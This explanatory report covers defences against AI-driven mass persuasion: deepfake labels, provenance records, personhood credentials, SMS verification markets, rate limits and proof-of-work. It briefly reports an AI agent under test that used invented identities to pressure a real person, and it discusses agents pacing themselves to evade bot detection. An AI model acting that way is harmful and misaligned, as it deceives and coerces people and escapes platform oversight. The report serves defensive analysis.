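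Labeling was worse on public posts than on the test uploads. In a sample of 500 posts, the researchers found 43 deepfakes among those on sensitive subjects such as war and elections, and only 14 of the 43 had a platform label. Deepfakes in the whole sample, including those found through AI-related keywords, had a median of 160,000 views. The annotators counted only content with clear signs of generation or manipulation, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes.

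Rijsbosch and colleagues summarise audits from 2025 which found that platforms relied mostly on creators to declare AI content. In June, the research group AI Forensics found labels on about half of the AI content in TikTok's top search results and on less than a quarter of it on Instagram. In August, it looked at TikTok accounts run by AI agents. Creators had labelled 30% of the posts and disclosed AI use in the captions of another 12%, while TikTok had labelled 1%.

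How platforms display labels also matters. In the 2026 data, every label on TikTok and X was directly visible, but on Instagram 40% of labels appeared only after the viewer opened the post's description.

### What a missing record proves

Few genuine photographs reach a viewer with a signed record. In October 2023, Leica began selling the first consumer camera that could create such a record. Digitec's *Sony lance un certificat d'authenticité pour les photos* lists ten Sony models that work with the company's verification service and gives a price of nearly 100 Swiss francs a year for the signing licence and a basic subscription. Google's current Pixel phones sign every photograph taken with the camera app by default.

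Let q be the share of incoming pictures that are fake and a the share of genuine pictures that arrive with a valid record. If no fake has a valid record, the chance that a picture without one is fake is

q / (q + (1 − q)(1 − a)).

Suppose that 10% of pictures are fake (q), half of all genuine pictures start with a record, and one record in ten is still attached when the picture reaches the viewer. Then 5% of genuine pictures arrive with a record (a), and a missing record raises the chance of a fake from 10% to only 10.5%. If a were 95%, a missing record would raise it to 69%. Better cameras alone won't raise a that far, because a depends equally on how many records survive.

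The official doesn't have to wait for everyone to adopt the standard, since a can be high for one source. If the ministry's own inspectors all use signing cameras and submit original files through a channel that preserves them, an unsigned picture in an inspector's name is a good reason to stop and call the inspector.

The absence of an AI mark is also poor evidence that a person made the content. The content may come from an AI tool that doesn't add marks, or somebody may have removed the mark.

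### Legal duties to mark AI content

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide generative AI to put machine-readable marks in its output. Those who use it to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that AI generated or altered the content. After the amendments of July 2026, both duties generally apply from 2 August 2026, but systems already on the market have until 2 December 2026. Rijsbosch and colleagues, who give these dates, expect enforcement to be difficult because many marks are easy to remove.

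The Act defines a deepfake as image, audio or video content, so its requirement to visibly disclose deepfakes does not cover a persuasive email. It also exempts people acting in a purely personal, non-professional capacity, who may include many of those posting deepfakes on social media.

A separate law, the Digital Services Act, covers platforms. It requires services with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to reduce systemic risks, and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as an optional way to do so. China and California have also passed rules on marking or disclosure. Members of the US Congress introduced two labelling bills in 2023, but neither passed, according to Stanford HAI's *Labeling AI-Generated Content May Not Change Its Persuasiveness* (2025).

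### Whether labels reduce persuasion

These laws would help against a persuasive AI if readers were less swayed by messages they knew were machine-made. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested this with 1,601 Americans. Each participant rated a policy from 0 to 100, read a message about it and rated it again. The researchers chose four policy topics on which few people hold firm views, which leaves room for persuasion: geoengineering, drug imports, salaries for college athletes and the liability of social media platforms.

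According to the preprint by Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), the AI model GPT-4o wrote every message, and the researchers edited its text only to correct factual errors. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three groups. The first was told that the information came from "an expert AI model trained in U.S. policy", the second was told that a human policy expert had written it, and the third was not told who wrote it.

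The messages moved views by 9.74 points on average. Of the participants who saw a label, 92.0% believed it, so the labels did get their information across. They had no significant effect on persuasion:

- Messages with the AI label moved views 0.11 points more than messages without a label (95% confidence interval −1.73 to 1.96).
- They moved views 1.04 points less than messages with the human label (−2.89 to 0.80).

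The labels also did not significantly change how accurate people thought the message was or whether they intended to share it. When the researchers excluded participants who had not believed their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of significance (P = 0.063). Among the subgroups, only older participants responded less to the AI label than to the human one.

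The experiment can't rule out a small effect. The largest reduction within the first interval would be 1.73 points, less than a fifth of the average shift. The data date from 2024, and the word "expert" may have made the AI label more flattering than a real platform's label would be.

Other experiments found that labels do make people more sceptical. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans social media posts with misleading AI-generated images. Labels lowered belief in the posts' claims by 0.21 standard deviations in one experiment and 0.25 in the other. The effect depended on the wording: in the first experiment, "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations and "manipulated" by 0.27. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* finds that the label makes readers doubt even headlines that are true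 or written by a human, because they assume that AI produced the whole story.

The content explains part of the difference. A photograph of a corroded cabinet persuades because it seems to show something that happened, and an AI label undermines that impression. An argument about the cost of repairs can be equally good whoever wrote it. The studies also measured different things. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025) measured both credibility and support in a random sample of 3,861 British adults, who read an article about a universal basic income. A label naming ChatGPT as the author lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.16 points on a five-point scale and reduced interest in the policy, but did not significantly change support for it.

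Some experiments did find that AI labels made content less persuasive. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which an "AI-written" label weakened corrections of health misinformation, although strong arguments partly made up for it. Labels may therefore work best against weak arguments, while defenders worry mainly about persuaders with strong ones.

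An origin check that only adds a label will not stop persuasion. The expected number of people persuaded is N × p, where N is the number of people reached and p is the average chance of persuading each one. A label leaves N unchanged and seems to lower p very little when the text is well argued. To reduce N, or to give someone time to check the claims, the origin check has to withhold or delay the message.

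### Choosing a response

For each incoming file, the ministry can decide in advance what its filter will do.

| Result of the check | Reasonable default | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Valid record | Deliver, and show who signed | A false claim gains credibility from a sound signature |
| Broken record | Hold, and ask the sender for the original | Honest senders wait if their software re-saved the file or their certificate expired |
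| No record | Decide on the other checks, but hold the file if this source normally signs | Many fakes get through |
| Declared AI origin | Label, and also hold the file if a decision depends on it as evidence | The label hardly weakens a good argument, and holding delays harmless uses such as illustrations |

The filter should log why a record failed. A simple display shows a changed file, an expired certificate and a revoked certificate all as "broken", but only the changed file suggests that someone altered the picture. If failures cluster around one newspaper or upload service, its software is the likely cause, as with forwarded email.

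If the ministry holds every file with an AI mark but delivers unmarked files at once, senders have a reason to remove the mark. The rule also delays senders who are open about using AI, including AI assistants that declare what they are, but not those who hide it. In the week of the contract decision, it would be fairer to hold any photograph that could change the outcome, marked or not, until an inspector has checked the cabinet in person.

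## Checking that a sender is one real person

Suppose the transport official does get three letters, apparently from a rail engineer, a passengers' group and a retired inspector, and all of them pass authentication. Personhood, the input h in the filter's rule, has to show whether three different people wrote them. This means checking that a real person is behind each account and that the same person isn't behind more than one. Most checks now in use establish only the first, and some do even that poorly.

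### The Sybil attack

The term "Sybil attack", meaning one actor posing as many, comes from computer science. In *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 Microsoft Research paper, Douceur asked how a computer on a large network can tell whether two others are different machines. Networks often store a file on several machines in case one fails or cheats, but the extra copies give no protection if a single machine is posing as all of them.

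Suppose no authority vouches for anyone. Two strangers can then prove that they are two only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as each solving a hard puzzle within the same minute. Douceur proved four limits on tests of this kind:

1. An attacker with ρ times the resources of the weakest honest participant can pass as ρ participants. If an old laptop can solve the puzzle in time, a data centre as powerful as 10,000 laptops can pass as 10,000 participants.
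2. If the tests do not all happen at once, an attacker can take them one after another and collect any number of identities.
3. If q existing members are enough to vouch for a newcomer, a group of q attackers can admit as many invented newcomers as it likes.
4. If honest members test newcomers at different times, even the weakest attacker can show a different identity to each group of q members. With 1,000 members and q set at 10, the attacker ends up with 100 accepted identities.

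Douceur concluded that a large network cannot rule out Sybil attacks without a central authority, because the alternatives require unrealistic conditions, such as nearly equal resources for everyone. Some systems rely on an authority without acknowledging it. One storage network identified machines partly by their IP addresses, so it depended on the bodies that allocate addresses. If those bodies had changed their practices for unrelated reasons, the network could have lost its protection.

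Websites have long used CAPTCHAs as a resource test. The visitor has to read distorted letters or pick out pictures, and the scarce resource is human perception. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) point out in *Personhood credentials* that deceptive campaigns used to depend on human labour, which limited their size and quality. AI systems can now solve CAPTCHAs and hold a conversation as a persona. In Douceur's terms, ρ is now roughly the number of copies of an AI system that an attacker can afford to run.

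Crude automation did damage even before that. Adler and colleagues cite a 2017 consultation on US internet rules that received nearly 18 million bot-generated comments. A ministry that holds its own consultation needs some way to count how many people responded, rather than how many submissions it received.

### Codes sent by text message

When someone opens an account, the platform usually texts a code to the phone number they gave and asks them to type it in. A correct code shows that the user can read texts sent to that number. The platform is relying on phone companies to establish identity, although they never promised to give each person only one number. Vendors with large banks of SIM cards sell these verifications in bulk.

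The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks what vendors charge for account verifications, which is a fair measure of how much the check costs an attacker. According to the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms*, the index covers more than 500 platforms in every country. The researchers identified 17 vendors, kept the ten with the most web traffic, and use four of them at a time to calculate prices. They also record how many verifications each vendor has in stock. Their December 2025 analysis in *Science* used data from July 2024 to July 2025.

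| Country | Average price | Platform, worldwide | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

The researchers attribute the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules that require photo ID. At the average British price, 1,000 accounts cost about $100, and at the average Japanese price they cost $4,930. Even the larger sum is small for a persuasion campaign. If each account contacts 100 people, the Japanese price adds about five cents per contact, while Simon cites an estimate that starts at $48 for persuading one voter. The price matters only if a cap limits each account to a few contacts.

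A purchased verification does not always work. The researchers successfully verified fake US Facebook accounts 21% of the time with one large vendor and more than 90% of the time with another. Much of the difference comes from the type of number. Many platforms now block virtual numbers, which companies sell in bulk for business use, but they can hardly tell a vendor's physical SIM card from an ordinary customer's. If failed attempts cost as much as successful ones, a 26-cent code that works 21% of the time still costs only $1.24 per working account.

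The researchers also looked at eight platforms in the 30 days before 61 national elections. Prices rose by an average of 12% on Telegram and 15% on WhatsApp, but the researchers found no link with elections on platforms such as Facebook and Instagram. They suggest this is because Telegram and WhatsApp show an account's phone number, so an influence operation needs local numbers. On Facebook, they argue, an account registered in Russia can discuss an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered.

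The explanation is plausible, but the index doesn't record who bought the accounts or why, and ordinary advertisers and scammers may also be busier before an election. A defender can treat the rise as a warning sign that somebody wants local accounts, but it is too small to be much of an obstacle to buyers, since 12% of Telegram's average price is about 11 cents.

A national rule on SIM cards can do less on platforms that hide which country a phone number comes from. Japan's high prices probably discourage fake Japanese accounts on WhatsApp, but on a platform that hides the number's origin, an attacker can buy a British account and write in Japanese. In April 2025 the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, and the researchers suggest using the index to see whether prices rise once the law takes effect. Russia has banned registration by third parties. By September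 2025, vendors had suspended sales of Russian verifications, but vendors based in Russia still sold verifications for other countries.

### How a personhood credential works

Phone companies don't check for duplicates, so an obvious remedy is an authority that does. But a single authority that confirmed everyone's identity on every website could also record what everyone did there. To avoid this, Adler and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Microsoft and several universities, propose a personhood credential, which shows that its holder is a real person with only one such credential from that issuer, without showing who the person is. The proposal relies on the fact that AI systems cannot pass as people in the physical world or break modern cryptography, however persuasive they become.

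Suppose the retired inspector is real and wants the ministry to know it. One version of the scheme works like this:

1. He enrols with an issuer, using evidence that has an offline component. He can appear in person, or present a passport, which he once had to go through in-person steps to get. The issuer checks that it has not already given him a credential.
2. His phone creates a pair of keys. The issuer adds the public key to its list of valid keys, and the private key stays on the phone. The issuer notes that someone has enrolled with this passport, but not which key belongs to it.
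3. When he writes to the ministry, his phone proves that it holds the private key for one of the keys on the list, without revealing which one.
4. The phone also calculates a number, called a nullifier, from his credential and the ministry's identity. The number is the same every time he writes to the ministry, so it works as a pseudonym. A newspaper's website would get a different number from the same credential, and neither the newspaper nor the ministry can work backwards to the credential.
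5. After a set period the credential expires, or the issuer checks that he is still the person using it.

The third step uses a zero-knowledge proof, which convinces someone that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. In a simple version, the ministry's computer sends the phone one of two questions at random, and repeats this many times. A phone with the right key can answer either question, but a cheat can prepare for only one and so has an even chance of passing each round. The cheat's chance of passing 20 rounds in a row is less than one in a million. No round reveals enough to work out the key.

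The nullifier partly solves the official's problem with the three letters. If one person wrote them all with one credential, the ministry sees the same number three times and counts one person, without learning a name. But Adler and colleagues favour several issuers, so that no single institution can decide who may take part online. One person can then hold a credential from each. If the ministry accepts I issuers and allows L accounts per credential, one person can pose as up to I × L people. With three issuers and one account per credential, one person could still have written all three letters.

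To count the writers, the ministry can tally each issuer's credential holders separately. If two of the three letters carry different credentials from one issuer and the third carries a credential from another, at least two people wrote them, provided that the first issuer gave each person only one credential.

### What the cryptography guarantees

That proviso matters because the scheme's mathematics cannot establish that an issuer did its job.

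| Property | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Only someone with the private key can produce a valid proof | Cryptography, as long as the key stays secret |
| A service cannot tell which credential is behind a proof | Cryptography |
| One credential gives one pseudonym per service, and services cannot link the pseudonyms | Cryptography |
| A real person enrolled | The issuer's check of documents, body or social ties |
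| Nobody enrolled twice | The issuer's search for duplicates |
| The issuer created no credentials for itself | The issuer's honesty, which auditors can test |
| The person who enrolled is using the credential now | The holder's conduct, the device and later checks |

The privacy guarantees cover only the credential. As Adler and colleagues note, websites can still recognise a visitor by their browser or a reused email address. In the inspector's case, the letter contains his address and probably his name.

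Issuers have three main ways to find duplicates. They can rely on existing documents if governments limit those to one per person, although about 850 million people have no official identity document. They can compare faces, fingerprints or irises, which nearly everyone has, but they then have to trust the scanners and protect very sensitive data. They can also rely on people to vouch for one another. Adler and colleagues think vouching can show that someone exists but cannot easily show that they have enrolled only once, because a person may have several separate circles of friends. A second weakness, which follows from Douceur's third limit, is that a small group that gets in can then vouch for people it has invented.

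Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer might also exploit weaknesses it knows about to issue fraudulent credentials for its own purposes. The ministry's choice of issuers is therefore a security decision. A government that runs influence operations, for example, would have a reason to issue credentials to people who don't exist, and every one of those credentials would pass the cryptographic test. If the number of valid credentials from one issuer suddenly jumped without matching growth in real enrolments, the ministry would have a reason to stop accepting that issuer's credentials.

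### What platforms use today

World ID is the best-known scheme that tries to check both that a user is a real person and that they have enrolled only once. To enrol, people have their irises scanned by a device called the Orb. World ID's developer is Tools for Humanity, co-founded by Sam Altman of OpenAI. Adler and colleagues (2024) cite an announcement that World ID had reached 6 million sign-ups by July of that year. Some governments had restricted its data collection, though some of those restrictions had since ended. Two rival systems were much smaller in 2022, when Proof of Humanity had roughly 17,000 members and Idena had several thousand. Adler and colleagues did not assess whether any of the three meets their requirements for a personhood credential.

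Large platforms have chosen lighter checks. On 25 March 2026, Reddit announced that it would ask some accounts to show that a human was behind them, according to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026). Reddit makes the request when it sees signs of automation, such as how fast an account posts. Biometric Update's *Reddit adds labeling for non-human accounts, weighs personhood verification methods* reports that Reddit told users these requests would be rare and would not amount to "sitewide human verification". Reddit instead labels bots that follow the rules.

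Engadget's *Reddit will prompt some accounts to 'verify humanness' in latest bot crackdown* says Reddit began with methods built into the user's device, such as Face ID and passkeys, and was still considering World ID. Reddit may restrict accounts that fail verification. It acknowledged that passkeys offer "no proof of individuality" and show only that a human probably did something.

X added a similar test, called a liveness check, in October 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X adds liveness check to counter bots* that X sends it to accounts whose activity suggests a bot. The user submits a selfie video or unlocks the phone with Face ID or Touch ID, and X plans to add an option to wave a hand at the camera. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining liveness detection*, defines a liveness check as a test meant to establish that a face, finger or voice belongs to a living person at the sensor rather than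 to a photograph or other imitation.

| Check | What a pass shows | Whether one person can pass for many accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Passkey | Someone with access to a registered device or password manager approved the request | Yes |
| Face ID or Touch ID | Someone enrolled on the phone unlocked it | Yes |
| Selfie video | A live face was probably in front of the camera | Yes, unless the platform compares faces across accounts |
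| Hand wave | A hand probably moved in front of the camera | Yes |
| World ID | The holder once enrolled an iris that the system had not seen before | No, if the service limits accounts per credential |

Video checks are also getting weaker. Adler and colleagues warned in 2024 that AI avatars could increasingly follow instructions such as "turn your head", which identity checkers had used to rule out recordings. Defenders who rely on selfie video should test it regularly against current software, because last year's pass rate may no longer hold.

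All of these platform checks have a further gap, because they begin with suspicion. Let t be the share of fake accounts that arouse it, and b the share of those that pass the check anyway. The share of fake accounts that remain is

1 − t(1 − b).

If 20% of fake accounts arouse suspicion and 10% of those pass the camera test, 82% of all fake accounts remain. A perfect test would still leave 80%, so in this example, better detection of suspicious accounts would help far more than a better camera test.

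An AI can avoid suspicion by posting at a human pace. It may then lose much of the advantage that Hackenburg and colleagues measured, but it can still run a thousand accounts at that pace. The News International's *Human or bot?* reports that Reddit removes an average of about 100,000 spam accounts a day, which gives a sense of the traffic but doesn't show how many fake accounts Reddit misses.

Checking only suspicious senders spares most honest users from having to prove anything. For a platform with hundreds of millions of users, that may justify missing some fake senders who look normal. The tradeoff is worse for the transport official, who has to worry about a single letter that looks normal.

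### Sold, rented and lent credentials

Even a proper personhood credential shows only that a real person enrolled, and someone else may be using it now. The University of Cambridge researchers describe small vendors that already resell existing accounts, or create them by hand and build them up for sale. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that the underground market for account registration was worth between $4.8 million and $128.1 million a year as of 2022, a range too wide to plan around. They also cite a report that criminals can buy photographs of people holding up their passports.

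Some people who lend their identities provide more than a photograph. The US Justice Department has prosecuted residents who let North Korean remote workers take jobs in their names and kept the employers' laptops at home. An employer who checked the name and delivery address found that both belonged to a real American. A personhood credential would not have stopped a willing lender, who could have enrolled honestly. Circumstantial signs were more useful, such as one home address receiving laptops for several unrelated employees.

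These lenders took a legal risk because the documents named them. A personhood credential hides the holder's name from the service, so someone who lends one has less reason to fear the police. The main penalty is that the service can shut the lender out.

Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a service lets one credential verify any number of accounts. People would verify accounts for a fee and hand them over to AI systems, much as workers now solve CAPTCHAs for a fraction of a cent. If a service instead accepts credentials from only one issuer and allows one account per credential, an attacker who wants 1,000 fake accounts needs 1,000 people to lend their credentials. If each wants $20, the total is $20,000, or 200 times what 1,000 text-message codes cost at the British average. The attacker also has to find those 1,000 people, and any one of them can report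 the scheme.

A persuader who wants to reach only the transport official needs one lender, or three for the three letters. The limit therefore protects well against a flood of fake voters but poorly against a few false experts. It protects even less if the lenders are willing to make the argument to her in their own names.

Issuers and services have three replies to lending, and each leaves something open.

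The first is device binding, which keeps the private key in a chip that prevents software from copying it. A seller can't sell the same credential to fifty buyers, because only one phone can use it. But the seller can give a buyer that phone, or keep it and approve the buyer's requests remotely. Signs of this include an account that is active at all hours, and approvals that regularly come from a different country than the rest of its activity.

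Repeated checks make a credential harder to sell because the original holder has to come back. If it expires after 90 days, a buyer gets at most 90 days of use before the seller has to enrol again. A continuing arrangement costs more than a single sale and gives the seller repeated chances to back out. However, honest holders also have to enrol again, and the issuer may need to keep a face scan or other identifying data to recognise them. Adler and colleagues suggest that some issuers may find short expiry dates easier than re-authentication that protects privacy.

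Someone who willingly lends their identity can still appear for every check. Veriff, an identity verification company, launched a product in autumn 2026 that tries to detect this. The Paypers' *Veriff launches Presence Verification tool* explains that a genuine face may belong to someone who is reading a script or following a fraudster's instructions, so the product analyses the session's video and audio for signs of coaching. Veriff claims accuracy above 98% but gives no independent test. If the figure were exactly 98% for both coached and honest sessions, and 1% of sessions were coached, then in 10,000 sessions the product would catch 98 of the 100 coached ones and wrongly flag 198 honest ones. About two thirds of alarms would be false, so a service should respond to an alarm with a second check rather than a ban.

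Revocation works well within one service. If the ministry finds that an account is deceptive, it can block the account's nullifier, and the same credential will not open another account there. The block doesn't spread to other services because the ministry cannot tell them or the issuer which credential is behind the account. The issuer could cancel the credential everywhere, but it does not know what the credential was used for.

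The victim of a theft will report it, and the issuer can then cancel the stolen credential if it has kept some way to identify it, but someone who lends out a credential has no reason to report it. If an issuer replaces credentials reported lost without making sure the old ones no longer work, some people will end up with two. Adler and colleagues recognise that easy recovery protects honest people who lose their phones but weakens the limit of one credential per person.

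Privacy protections also make it harder to detect people lending their credentials. An issuer that saw every use of a credential could notice one active on forty services at once. Unlinkable pseudonyms are designed to prevent that kind of record, so each service has to find lenders using only its own logs.

### People who authorise AI agents

Some services will want to let people openly lend their credentials to AI assistants. Adler and colleagues describe an imaginary marketplace where assistants post listings and negotiate for their users. Some assistants admit to being AI but claim to represent a person who does not exist. With a personhood credential, a user can authorise an assistant, which can then prove that it represents a real person without revealing who. If the assistant causes harm and its user does nothing about it, the marketplace can suspend the user's right to authorise other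 assistants.

The pseudonym also links all the assistants that one person runs under the same credential. If a seller used five of them to pose as rival buyers and push up a price, the marketplace would see the same pseudonym on all five and could treat them as one bidder. Likewise, fifty agents that write to the ministry under one credential should count as one correspondent.

Adler and colleagues argue that agents with honest users will want to show a credential, which will make agents without one look suspicious. This follows only if honest users can get credentials easily. As long as most people have none, a missing credential is weak evidence of deception, just as a missing provenance record is for a photograph.

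Authorisation makes someone answerable to the service, but Adler and colleagues acknowledge that it does not identify that person to anyone the agent harms. A victim who wants to sue needs to get the person's name some other way. The credential also does not show whether the person has read what the agent wrote. The service may have trouble noticing when a user opens an account with a credential and then hands the account to an agent.

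Some platforms allow AI writing. Reddit lets people post AI-written text that follows its rules. Its chief executive, Steve Huffman, wants to know whether a human is using the site "regardless of the tooling", as quoted in Biometric Update's *Reddit CEO weighs biometrics, passkeys for proof of personhood*. A person can therefore honestly meet Reddit's standard while a model writes every word, and the resulting messages may be as persuasive as those from an unattended bot.

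For this reason, a yes or no is too crude a value for h. The ministry's filter could record whether a person approved this message, whether an agent sent it with a person's general permission, or whether somebody passed a check when the account was new. Approval of each message is the strongest of these, but people may start approving messages out of habit. A person who approves 200 letters in ten minutes has not read them, and the filter can detect this from the timing of the approvals, without analyzing the text.

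An agent may also act under names that nobody has authorised. The UK AI Security Institute's *Incident Report* describes an agent under test in July 2026 that used several invented identities to pressure a real person, who refused. A personhood check on every new account would have affected all of those identities, since none belonged to a real person. If someone had given the agent a credential, it could have verified one identity, but a limit of one account per credential would have left the others unverified. Checks made only after an account looks suspicious might not have affected any of them before the person had to decide whether to comply.

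## Limiting how many people a sender can reach

Tailored persuasion used to be limited because a person had to write each message. *The End of Trust* (Zafar, Nemecek and Ayday, 2026) argues that digital security came to depend on that limit. A convincing deception took weeks of research into one target, so criminals saved the effort for a few valuable people and sent everyone else crude messages that filters could catch. AI agents can now research and write to thousands of people at once. A rate limit caps v, the volume input in the filter's rule, which replaces some of the lost constraint.

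### The token bucket

A common way to enforce such a cap is the token bucket algorithm. Suppose the ministry gives every outside account a bucket that holds at most 10 tokens and gains one every 72 minutes, or 20 a day. Writing to a new recipient uses one token. If the bucket is empty, the message waits for the next token, and if the bucket is full, no tokens are added.

An account that has been silent for a week can therefore write to 10 new people at once, but it must then wait 72 minutes to write to an eleventh. In any period of t days, it can reach at most 10 + 20t new people, or 30 in one day and 610 in thirty. The bucket size sets the largest burst the ministry tolerates, and the refill rate sets the long-run average. Honest senders sometimes need to write to several new people at once, for example to invite ten people to a meeting.

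For each account, the server stores only the number of tokens left and the time of the last update. If an account had 4 tokens at 9:00 and writes to someone new at 12:36, 216 minutes have passed, so the server adds 3 tokens, subtracts 1 and stores 6.

A simpler cap resets on a fixed date, which permits a larger burst. If the cap is 150 new contacts per calendar month, an account can reach 300 people in two days by using one month's allowance on the last day and the next month's allowance the day after. A bucket of 10 tokens that gains five a day has almost the same monthly average but allows only 20 contacts in two days.

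### What to count

| What the cap counts | Honest people it burdens | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | People who write often to the same friends | One long, well-argued message |
| New contacts | Journalists, recruiters, people organising an event | Repeated messages to someone already contacted |
| Unanswered messages | Job applicants, researchers who write to strangers | A sender who gets replies |
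| Forwards | People who pass on useful notices | Text written afresh for each recipient |

Capping new contacts is usually the best choice against mass persuasion, because it directly limits how many people a sender can reach. Capping messages can also help within a conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues held their AI to human length and speed, it no longer outperformed coached debaters, so limits on message length and speed can lower the persuasion rate p itself.

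A cap on unanswered messages treats a reply as a sign that the recipient welcomes the contact, so it lets the best writers reach the most people. If the cap is U unanswered messages and a share w of recipients reply, the sender can contact about U / (1 − w) people. With U set at 20, a sender who gets replies from 10% of recipients can reach about 22 people, while one who gets replies from 80% can reach 100. Sender reputation scores have the same weakness. A defender who expects a highly persuasive AI should count every new contact, whether or not the person replies.

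### WhatsApp's limits

WhatsApp has tried most of these caps on a very large scale. Its messages are end-to-end encrypted, so the company can't screen their text on its servers, and volume limits are among the few checks it can still use.

In 2018, WhatsApp began a trial that let users forward a message to at most 20 chats at a time, or five in India, and it announced a worldwide limit in January 2019 (Owen 2019, Nieman Lab). The company said the early limits reduced forwards by 25%, according to The Next Web's *WhatsApp sees 70% drop in viral message forwards after applying limits*. In April 2020, Meta's *Keeping WhatsApp Personal and Private* announced a stricter limit for messages that had already been forwarded many times, which users could now forward to only one chat at a time. Within weeks, WhatsApp reported a 70% fall in these "highly forwarded" messages worldwide (quoted in 9to5Google).

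The 70% is the company's own count, and it covers only messages that the app recognised as highly forwarded. If people copied a text or saved a video and sent it again as new, the count would fall even though the material still spread. The rule also limits each act of forwarding rather than the total, so it slows down a determined user but doesn't stop them from forwarding the same message to twenty chats, one after another.

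Independent evidence suggests that these gaps matter. *Don't Break the Chain* analysed about 10 million messages from 1,101 public WhatsApp groups in Brazil devoted to politics. It found that users could easily share media beyond the forwarding limits. It also found that when WhatsApp had flagged content as forwarded many times, 59% of the duplicates did not carry the flag. Public political groups probably contain more determined sharers than family chats do, so the limits may work better elsewhere. Forwarding limits are in any case poorly suited to countering AI persuasion, since a model can write a new message for every recipient instead of forwarding one.

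WhatsApp's newer caps apply to first contact. In October 2025 it was testing a monthly limit on messages that get no reply, according to MacRumors' *WhatsApp Testing Message Limits to Combat Spam* (2025). A reply removed the message from the count, and the company expected the average user never to reach the limit. By September 2026 this had become a cap on new chats. According to Pulzo's *WhatsApp cambiará la forma de iniciar conversaciones*, the cap covers people who have never exchanged messages with the sender or have not answered earlier ones, and the count restarts on the first of each month. Users who reach the cap can still write in active chats.

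Martínez Sánchez, in *WhatsApp limitará los nuevos chats*, puts the cap at 150 new chats a month, a figure that other outlets do not give. He reports that some users were temporarily blocked from their accounts and could regain access within a day by requesting a review. By 2 October, some people were seeing a notice in the app that they could not start new chats until the monthly renewal (El Pilón's *¿Podría usted quedarse sin enviar mensajes en WhatsApp?*). It is too early to know how much spam the cap prevents.

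Companies that use WhatsApp's business platform have different limits. According to Meta's *Messaging Limits*, updated in May 2026, a new business can message 250 different people in any rolling 24-hour period, not counting customers in an open service conversation. That allows 7,500 contacts in thirty days, 50 times the reported cap for ordinary users. The daily limit rises to 2,000 once the business verifies itself or builds a record of well-rated messages, then to 10,000 and 100,000, and is finally removed. To move up, the business must have used at least half of its current limit in the past week and kept its message quality high. If the quality rating depends on how recipients react, a persuasive sender will move up quickly, so a defender should base higher limits on verified identity rather than ratings.

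WhatsApp also changed how it limits businesses. Until 7 October 2025 each phone number had its own limit, but now all of a company's numbers share one, according to Alibaba Cloud's *Changes to WhatsApp messaging limits*. The shared limit works because the company has registered its numbers together, which a persuader with a thousand separate accounts won't do.

### Charging for contact

A service can charge for messages above a limit instead of blocking them. In March 2025 WhatsApp planned to give businesses 250 customised broadcast messages a month free and charge for the rest, according to Dataconomy's *WhatsApp Business gets hit with new messaging limits* (2025).

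Charging for email is an old idea. Dwork and Naor (1992), in *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail*, proposed that senders should pay with computing time rather than money:

1. The sender's computer combines the message, the time and the recipient's address and reduces them to a short hash.
2. It solves a moderately hard puzzle based on that hash, which might take 10 seconds.
3. The recipient's computer checks the answer in perhaps a hundredth of a second, and discards the message if the answer is wrong or the time is out of date.

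One of Dwork and Naor's puzzles is to find a square root modulo a large prime number. Modulo 23, for example, 6 is a square root of 13, because 6² is 36, which leaves 13 when divided by 23. Checking an answer takes one multiplication, but finding one takes at least about as many as the prime has binary digits, or roughly a thousand for the size they suggest. The hash includes the recipient's address, so a sender who writes to a million people has to solve a million puzzles. Each recipient keeps a list of correspondents, such as friends, who can skip the puzzle.

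It is hard to set a proof-of-work puzzle that stops spammers without stopping everyone else. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) uses real data to calculate how long the puzzle would need to take. It estimates that an average machine sent about 60 legitimate emails a day, not counting mailing lists, and that a spammer's machine cost about $1 a day to run. If advertisers pay up to 0.1 cents per message, the spammer breaks even at 1,000 messages a day, or 2,000 once wages are included. To limit a machine to 2,000 messages a day, each puzzle has to take 43 seconds.

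That leaves a 33-fold gap between the average honest sender and the spammer, but spammers would buy faster machines, which cuts the gap to about eightfold. Spammers can also hijack other people's computers. If they controlled a million of them, keeping spam to 1% of legitimate email would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages, only about four times the honest average, with a puzzle that takes nearly six minutes. Many honest people send far more than the average. Among some 50,000 customers of a British internet provider, these limits would have blocked legitimate mail from about 0.6% to 1.6% over a full day. Measured by the hour, they would have affected 5% to 13%, because many people switch on a computer shortly before they send their mail.

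*Proof of Work (Cannot, Can, Does Currently) Work* notes that proof of work would burden low-power devices most. One response is to require more computation from strangers than from known correspondents. Laurie and Clayton accept that exemptions could help, but expect such hybrid schemes to be complex and fragile.

A puzzle must cost the sender more to deter persuasion than to deter spam. If a campaign values each persuaded person at V, and each contact has a probability p of persuading someone, it will pay up to V × p per contact, so a better persuader will pay more. Suppose V is $48, the low estimate that Simon cites for the current cost of persuading one voter. With p at 1%, the campaign can pay 48 cents per contact, or 480 times the highest spam price that Laurie and Clayton considered. At their cost of $1 a day per machine, a puzzle expensive enough to deter the campaign would occupy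 a computer for more than eleven hours. With p at 10%, it would take almost five days, which is longer than any honest stranger would wait to send an email.

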